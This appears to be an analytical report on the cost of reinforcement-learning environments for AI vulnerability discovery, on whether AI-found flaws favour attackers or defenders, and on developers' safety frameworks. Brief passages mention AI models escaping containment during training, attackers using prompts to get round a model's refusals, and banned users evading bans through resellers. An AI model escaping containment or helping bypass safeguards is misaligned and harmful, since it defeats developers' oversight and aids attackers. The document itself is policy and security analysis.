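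These prices are for programming and office work. Bugcrowd sells security environments but hasn't published a price. Labour time gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to make a security task by hand. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experts who spent 5 to 24 hours turning one published vulnerability into a working task. At $100 an hour, that would cost $500 to $2,400, close to the usual range for other subjects.

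AI agents can now do much of this work for a few dollars. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-Genie, a team of agents that rebuilds an old version of a program and triggers a published flaw in it. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents a similar system, TAILOR. *SecProbe* (2026) generates new security tasks in whole projects, and *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) plants new flaws in real programs.

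| System | What it produces | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | A working reproduction of a published flaw | About $2 for a success, and up to $4 on average for a failure |
| TAILOR | The same | $2.79 on average, with half of cases under $1.34 |
| SecProbe | A security task in a whole project | About $0.64 |
| CyberForge | A planted flaw and an input that triggers it | $0.25 for electricity, or $0.42 at commercial prices for running the model |

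CyberForge shows that the effort goes into creating flaws that a grader can confirm, which is much harder than writing something that only looks like a flaw. An agent weakens one part of a real program, for example by removing the badge printer's length check. The altered program must still pass its own tests, and the agent must supply an input that triggers the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts met these conditions. In a simplified version of one of the system's two methods, 68% of the alterations compiled and passed the program's tests, but the system couldn't prove that any of them was a vulnerability.

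The low price also depends on other people's earlier work. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, so they already had containers, build instructions and fuzzing harnesses. The price also excludes the researchers' own time. Half of the planted flaws changed at most two lines of code, and most were memory errors. Lbath and colleagues found that the changes touch about as many functions as real fixes do, but this doesn't measure how hard the flaws are to find.

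### Attempting them

Once agents can make tasks this cheaply, running models on the tasks costs more than building them. *SecProbe* estimates that generating 353 tasks would cost about $226, but budgets $5,000 for nine models to attempt each task once in each of two scaffolds. In RL, a single model attempts each task dozens of times.

The best-known estimate of this cost comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. Their calculation has two steps:

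64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

The 64 attempts match the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and $15 was the public price for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues based the length of each attempt on a forecast that the average for advanced tasks, about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, would grow fivefold within a year. They also assumed that a developer would use each task in about five experiments or final training runs.

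They conclude that developers should spend thousands of dollars on building each task, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. This argument suits a company that sells expensive tasks, but it is still reasonable to the extent that a faulty grader can ruin a costly run. It depends heavily on the $2,400 figure.

In the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argued that Mechanize probably overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. He said that companies train on many smaller tasks, and that a model's public price can easily be three times what its developer pays for the compute. He also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute, because they can buy more processors from an established industry but can't expand the production of good tasks as quickly.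 He accepted that the overstatement would be smaller for the hardest programming tasks, and roughly guessed that the compute for one of those would cost $10 to $1,000.

More recent security figures support part of this objection. In *CWE-bench* (2026), eleven agents looked for flaws in software and repaired them, for $0.04 to $3.87 per attempt. Mechanize's assumptions imply $7.50 per attempt. The most successful agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, cost $1.85 per attempt, so 64 attempts would cost about $118 instead of $480.

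An open-ended search can cost much more than a repair. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD averaged nearly $20 a run, so a group of 64 attempts would cost almost $1,300. Most such groups would contain no success to learn from, because the search took about a thousand runs to find the flaw. Mechanize's figure may therefore be too high for practice on known flaws and too low for practice on discovery.

### Xiaomi's bill

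Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* reports that complete RL runs on two modern models cost $2.6 million for the larger and $0.9 million for the smaller. These figures cover all subjects, from programming to visual design. For the larger model, the attempts took 43.8% of the cost (about $1.1 million), updating the weights took 43.5% (also about $1.1 million), and grading took the remaining 12.7% ($330,000).

Security made up 4% of the tasks. If those tasks cost as much as the average task, security training for the larger model cost roughly $100,000. The true figure could be quite different, because the average length of an attempt varied 90-fold across Xiaomi's task sources.

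Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps with 1,568 tasks in each. If that was the whole run, the model worked on about 47,000 tasks, counting any repeats separately. Training would then have cost about $55 each time the larger model worked on a task, and $19 for the smaller model. Mechanize's equivalent figure is $480.

The difference comes mostly from the number and length of the attempts. Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts per task, compared with 64 in Mechanize's calculation, and each averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens instead of 500,000. The larger model's attempts cost about $12 per million tokens, not far below Mechanize's $15, so the markup that Greenblatt mentions explains little of the gap. Mechanize's calculation also leaves out grading and weight updates, which made up more than half of Xiaomi's bill, so comparing the attempts alone would show an even wider gap.

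Developers of the most advanced models may still pay something like Mechanize's price, because they train larger models on longer tasks. But Xiaomi's spending shows that a company can train a capable model for far less. After Xiaomi corrected faulty tasks in CyberGym, the final versions of its larger and smaller models reproduced 94.0% and 95.1% of the flaws in the test. The larger model did much better on harder tests, scoring 66.3% on SEC-bench Pro against the smaller model's 47.5%, and 47.9% on ExploitBench against 25.3%. Some of that lead must come from its size, so the scores don't show how much the extra $1.7 million of RL helped.

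### An illustration with 10,000 tasks

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 security tasks. That number is plausible for a serious training run, since Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks to train V3.2. The table below shows a hypothetical budget.

| Expense | Assumed rate | Cost for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tasks | $200 to $2,000 each | $2 million to $20 million |
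| Generating tasks automatically | $0.42 to $2.79 each | $4,200 to $27,900 |
| Compute at Mechanize's rate | $2,400 each, for five uses | $24 million |
| Compute at Xiaomi's rate | $19 to $55 per use, for five uses | $1 million to $2.8 million |

The developer would pay $26 million to $44 million with bought tasks at Mechanize's rate, or about $1 million to $3 million with generated tasks at Xiaomi's rate. The cheaper version would train the model on known or planted flaws, mostly of kinds that are easy to check. Neither version includes the long searches the model would need to practice discovery.

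Both also assume that the developer already has a capable model. Xiaomi trained its larger model on 30 trillion tokens before RL, roughly 300 times as many as it processed in 30 RL steps. A developer could avoid this expense by starting from someone else's released model, but would then be limited by that model's abilities.

The totals also leave out salaries. Xiaomi's engineers had to keep thousands of processors working together during its run. Processors developed memory errors, a network fault cut off the grader, and a separate failure crashed the machines running the security tasks. The isolation and monitoring that OpenAI added after its models escaped would raise the cost further.

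Failed experiments can cost as much as successful ones. In one run of Xiaomi's larger model, work became badly unbalanced across the model's internal parts over the first 20 steps. The company fixed this by freezing the component that assigns the work. If that run was the same size as the final one, those 20 steps would have cost about $1.7 million. A developer with money for only one attempt could easily end up with nothing.

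### Experts, quality and graders

More money doesn't quickly produce more good tasks. Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need*, a sales page, offers 50 security tasks that each require the agent to make a working change to a live system. The company says it can produce 30 more a week. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take more than six years. Several suppliers could share the work, but they would compete for many of the same experts.

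One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is harder. A researcher worried that contractors might have language models write the tasks. A developer who pays for an expert's knowledge may then get work that an agent could have produced for a dollar.

Automatically generated tasks still need checking. When Luo and colleagues used their system on 454 recent vulnerabilities, 66.2% resulted in tasks that passed a careful manual check. TAILOR's creators replayed 51 cases in which the system had reported observing a vulnerability's effect, and saw the effect again in only 36. If an expert spent half an hour checking each of 10,000 generated tasks, the work would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. At $100 an hour, it would cost $500,000, at least 18 times as much as generating the tasks.

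The third scarce input is a reliable grader. Xiaomi's check against old crash records costs almost nothing to run, but it works only for known flaws, so experts would have to judge reports of unknown ones. Xiaomi's 30-step run included about 30,000 attempts at security tasks. Spending an hour of expert time on each, at $100 an hour, would cost about $3 million, more than the whole run cost. Automatic checks for harm could reduce that cost, though less for permission errors than for memory errors.

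### Who could pay

The leading laboratories could easily afford this. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The most expensive version of the illustration, at $44 million, is about 0.2% of that projection. These companies also have strong models to start from, and their main limits are probably the supply of good tasks and the time of people who can check them.

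A large technology company outside this group can afford it too, as Xiaomi has shown. Large-scale RL seems to have become more accessible quickly. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that most Chinese laboratories were still at an early stage with it, and that Qwen's developers were using only about 5% as much compute for all later training as for the initial stage. But Kourabi and Patel also believed that the American company Surge was selling training data to Chinese laboratories, so a developer doesn't have to make everything itself.

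Tens of millions of dollars would be a small sum for the defence or intelligence budget of a wealthy state, which would have more trouble finding a capable base model, thousands of processors and engineers who have done this before. Some governments could get all three from a domestic AI company, while others would have to start from a publicly released model. An intelligence agency may have an advantage over any company if it keeps a collection of unpublished flaws, because it can use them as practice tasks whose answers don't appear in any model's training data.

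Smaller companies could afford RL on smaller models. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that an RL run outside security, on a model with 8 billion weights, took about three days on four processors. At $3 an hour per processor, the run would cost less than $900. Xiaomi has released about 1,000 of its security tasks for free, along with a model with 9 billion weights. RL on those tasks raised the model's score from 31.3% to 47.0% on a small test of reproducing flaws.

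A specialised model like this could be useful to a company that can't send its code to an outside provider. Otherwise it may be cheaper to rent a stronger model. In the CyberForge study, Lbath and colleagues used a single processor to train a model with 31 billion weights to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The share of flaws it could repair rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, slightly below GPT-5.4-mini's 74.0%. Neither of these small projects trained a model to find unknown flaws.

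A criminal group could probably pay for training on this small scale, and a rich one might afford a run like Xiaomi's. But the group would also need to recruit specialists, obtain the processors without attracting attention, and wait months for a model that might be worse than existing ones. It would usually get more for its money by running a finished model, since the developer has already paid for the training.

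## Does automated discovery help attackers or defenders more?

Criminals can rent or download a model for automated discovery instead of training their own. Defenders can do the same, often with better access to the source code and the people who wrote it. Who gains more depends on which side finds a flaw first and how quickly a fix reaches vulnerable machines.

The argument that attackers will gain has four premises: finding flaws becomes cheap enough for many more people to do it, attacks follow soon after a flaw becomes known, fixes take much longer to reach users, and capable models spread to people their developers would never have approved. If all four are true, attackers will have a growing supply of flaws to use before anyone repairs them. The evidence is strongest for slow fixes and weakest for the idea that attackers already use AI to find many unknown flaws.

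### Who can find flaws now

A reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, who had no coding experience, found an unknown vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 steered him towards WordPress plugins, which add features to websites, and he chose a file manager and code editor installed on more than 40,000 sites. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. The organisation that received his report confirmed the flaw within a day.

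Otto concludes that for many kinds of bug the barrier to discovery has disappeared. His experience shows that a beginner can sometimes succeed, even without the strongest models. But we can't infer much from one success about how many beginners try and fail, and a reporter who found nothing would have had less to write about. He also picked a fairly easy target, since plugins account for more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. An attacker would still need an administrator to fall for the trick, and Otto doubts that the flaw will rival the ones in PHP.

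Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step that usually involves a code, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once.

Google was highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The exploit script contained long explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score, all typical of code written by language models. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code.

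The best-documented criminal zero-day of this kind may never have harmed anyone. The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. Google told the developer about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack.

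The flaw was an unsafe exception that the developer had written into the login rules, not a memory error, and the program would have run normally when somebody used the exception. The published training tasks mostly reward crashes, so they would give a model little practice with flaws like this. Google thinks language models are increasingly good at spotting such contradictions anyway, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

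Google also saw groups linked to China and North Korea using AI for vulnerability research. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases to consult, which could improve its results without any training.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, half of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities that Google examined allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. That share may be high partly because researchers direct their agents toward serious flaws, since few people would spend money looking for harmless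 ones.

### How quickly attacks follow

Google's security firm Mandiant tracks how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after the developer releases a patch. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects Mandiant's figures. A negative figure means the typical attack began before there was a patch.

| Period | Days from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
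| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

Most of this decline happened before AI agents could build serious exploits, so AI can't have caused most of it. The figures also cover only exploited flaws, and attackers ignore most flaws. They still show that defenders already had little time to spare when these agents appeared.

Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers still exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, but AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. The true share could be higher, because an attacker who uses a model to prepare an exploit may leave no sign of it on the victim's network. Google identified its criminal case only because the attackers had left the model's notes in their script.

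Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google attributes the rise to attackers turning high-risk flaws into exploits more quickly "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for unknown flaws.

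A patch shows where the flaw was. If the developers of a badge printer release an update that adds a length check, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one lacked it. An attacker then knows the flaw exists and doesn't have to search the program for it. Every flaw that a defender's agent finds will eventually produce a hint like this, which attackers can use against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

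Recent attacks fit that pattern. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes an attack system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. In another case, ransomware criminals used AI agents to break into systems at the edge of company networks and steal data, with a person approving the agents' work. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) estimates that they targeted 62 organisations. As far as the reports indicate, neither attack depended on finding a zero-day.

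AI can also make an old bug dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that somebody noticed one of the PHP bugs in 2024, but people didn't consider it significant. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to buy time, and that the gap is closing. Developers have probably put off fixing many other known bugs because they seemed too difficult to exploit.

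### What happened with PHP

The PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, are the best test so far of what happens when specialists with AI find a very serious flaw in widely used software. PHP's maintainers planned to release the fixes on October 21, 2026, before anyone published the details, but Mowshowitz reports that the secrecy failed more than six hours before the planned release.

By then other people had already found the problem. Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes repaired versions of open-source software, heard the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same issue by telling a leading model little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The team knew there was something to find, so this wasn't quite discovery. But the maintainers' public notice of two critical vulnerabilities gave everyone else the same clue.

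*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates attackers' first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before the patches. It is unclear whether those attackers found the flaws themselves or heard about them. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's network detected attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days, 17 of them before the flaws had public catalogue entries.

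The disaster many people expected had not happened by late October. New sources of attacks on CrowdSec's network stayed at about 130 a day, and no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation on October 26. A researcher had also seen attackers succeed several times against honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract them. But Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws.

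Discovery was therefore easy to repeat and attackers moved quickly, but writing a reliable exploit was hard enough to give defenders some time. Defenders can't count on that delay next time, because attackers with a system like GPT-6 Cyber could remove much of it. In a Linux kernel run that OpenAI reported in November, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws within ten days.

### Why fixes arrive slowly

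A fix protects people only after somebody writes, tests, releases and installs it, and AI mostly speeds up the writing. *The find-fix asymmetry* collects figures from the security company Edgescan showing that serious flaws in web applications take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair, with little improvement over several years. Mandiant's figures come from different systems, so the exact gap between the two isn't meaningful, but a difference between weeks and days is too large for more careful measurement to eliminate.

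Some of the delay in patching comes from vendors working out which of their products are affected. Many products contain PHP, for example. Five days after the PHP fix, Cisco had confirmed several affected products and was still investigating others, and Oracle was still adding to its list. A customer of either company might have been ready to install a patch on the first day but had nothing to install.

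An organisation's size also matters. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget suffer most. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Home and office routers are probably worse off, because their owners seldom update them, and one of the attackers that Google describes was using AI to look for flaws in them.

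The people who write the fixes are also short of time. In its June account of Patch the Planet, OpenAI acknowledged that maintainers must sort through more reports with the same resources, and that "discovery alone does not protect users". Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first round, which covered 19 open-source projects, compared with about 1,000 covered by OSS-Fuzz.

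Faster patching also has a limit. Mandiant's recent figures suggest that attacks often begin before a patch exists, so even a company that installs every update within an hour can be too late. The only complete protection is to find the flaw before attackers do, which is the main argument for giving defenders the best search tools.

### How far capable models have spread

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months (late November 2026 to late May 2027). They expected building exploits to require much less expertise as a result.

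For commercial models, the forecast was, if anything, too cautious. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, less than four months later. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview took full control on about half of the flaws. However, the public can use Astra only with safeguards that block much of this work, so public access to the model does not include full access to its security skills.

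People can still build serious attacks with a public model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW built an attack on Chrome in six days. The attack combined three bugs, all since fixed by Google, and could run commands on the Windows computer running the browser. XBOW's staff are specialists, so a beginner might not have managed it, but a criminal group can employ specialists too.

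Open-weight models would matter more for the threat argument, because the developer can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded the weights, and a user can train the model further to stop it refusing requests. These models trail closed ones, though not by a huge margin on some tasks. In the Mastermind study, the open-weight GLM 5.1 came within 14 points of GPT-5.5 when both had the trained planner. But Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, reproduced only two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

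Open-weight models can also find unknown bugs, as Kimi-K2.6 did in SWE-Test's open search. None of these results comes close to the exploits Mythos Preview built in April, so they don't fulfil Anthropic's forecast for models anyone can use without restrictions. But the forecast has almost six months left, and other developers are catching up. Xiaomi's larger model scored 47.9% on ExploitBench, although that score may include credit for partial progress.

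### What defenders gain

People who expect automated discovery to favor defenders usually cite fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues note that many once worried fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they became more important to defenders, and services such as OSS-Fuzz now run them constantly on widely used software. Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen eventually with language models, but warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

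Defenders have several of the same advantages with AI agents that they had with fuzzing. They have the source code and know how to build and run the program. They can test each change before releasing it, whereas attackers usually see only the finished product. A defender also has to find a flaw only once, because the fix then protects everyone who installs it.

A fix can also make exploits that attackers have already developed useless. After Mozilla repaired the flaw OpenAI had found, most of the Firefox entrants withdrew from Pwn2Own, and nobody successfully attacked the browser there. Defenders benefit from fixing the flaws that are easiest to find, because those are the ones attackers are most likely to have.

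How much automated discovery helps defenders depends heavily on how thoroughly they search. Suppose a browser has 200 exploitable flaws, a criminal group can find 20 of them, and the developers' search is unrelated to the group's. If the developers have fixed 150 flaws, the group will still have about five left and may need only one. If the developers have fixed 198, the chance that the group has any left is about 19%. Real searches overlap more than this, which helps defenders, but developers also keep adding code with new flaws.

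deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, makes the long-run case for Google. Once developers build these abilities into the way they write software, code should become harder to exploit than ever. He also calls the transition a "critical window of risk". The optimistic part seems plausible for Chrome, which has well-paid developers and updates itself. It is much less convincing for a router whose manufacturer stopped supporting it years ago.

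Fuzzing is an imperfect precedent because attackers gain more from agents than they did from fuzzers. When a fuzzer causes a crash, a person has to work out whether the flaw is exploitable, which used to take an expert days or weeks. An agent can find the flaw and write the exploit in one run.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for roughly 80 searches as expensive as OpenAI's kernel run. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

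The credits are worth 25 times as much as the donations. Partners can use some of the credits to write and test fixes, but the volunteers who have to read the resulting reports need time more than credits. By May the partners had found flaws faster than people could verify and patch them, so the project's greatest need was probably not more money for searching.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on repairs. Its *Daybreak* (2026) describes a set of security tools and partnerships that the company expanded in June to speed up patching "end-to-end". Maintainers who join Patch the Planet also get free access to OpenAI's models. This responds more directly to the shortage of time, although experts still have to check the work.

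Defenders can also use AI in an emergency. After the PHP announcement, the Internet Archive's staff used Claude to write fixes for the older versions of PHP they were running, and tested the fixes with simulated attacks by models on their own computers. The site was offline only briefly. A small business with the same outdated software and no engineers would have had access to similar models, but nobody who could ask the right questions or judge the answers.

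So the answer depends on the defender. Software with active developers and automatic updates should become safer, possibly quite soon. Organisations that patch slowly could be worse off even if defenders find every flaw first, because attackers can use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs.

### When a model is too dangerous to release freely

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

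- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met it. The main published evidence was Astra's unplanned discovery of two zero-days in Chrome's engine and its attacks on a browser and an operating system. That evidence doesn't quite match the definition, because it covers only a few systems and experts led the strongest tests. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have chosen to be cautious, which would be sensible when waiting for proof could mean releasing the model before the proof arrived.

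The other two leading developers took different approaches. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) bases its cyber threshold on whether a model would help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what people care about than a list of abilities, but harder to test because it requires guessing how attackers and defenders will behave. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version) had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed the discovery of new zero-day exploits among the abilities to watch and suggested tiered access as a possible response.

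Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, and it now uses tiered access. Since October 6, 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer automatic blocks on security work. Project Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level.

Anyone can use OpenAI's Astra, but at launch only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added separate classifiers to detect misuse. In tests with prompts designed to get round these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

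That is a big improvement, but a patient attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. The other safeguards should catch some of those attempts, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. But Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers already get anonymous access to premium models through resellers and automated sign-ups, so a banned attacker may only need to get a new account.

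The restrictions also slow down honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work and said it would adjust them. A well-known security company can apply for fuller access, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may not bother. If criminals get around the restrictions while volunteers remain limited by them, the security of the least protected software could fall further behind.

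### Rules for the training itself

OpenAI's framework applies to development as well as release, because a model with these abilities could cause harm on its own before any customer uses it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back some larger RL runs while it set higher safety and security standards for their training environments. It restarted the largest on August 28. OpenAI also encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model like it.

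These rules are about keeping a model contained. They don't limit which skills a developer may train or which flaws it may put into a task, and they bind only the company that wrote them.

Some laws also apply to development. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, not only from selling them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. An escape during training could fall under either law if it were serious enough.

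Both laws regulate developers and their models, but neither sets standards for RL environments or restricts who may buy them. Whether a model is covered depends heavily on the amount of computing used to train it. A specialised security model as small as the Antares models would be far below either law's computing threshold, whatever tasks its developers trained it on.
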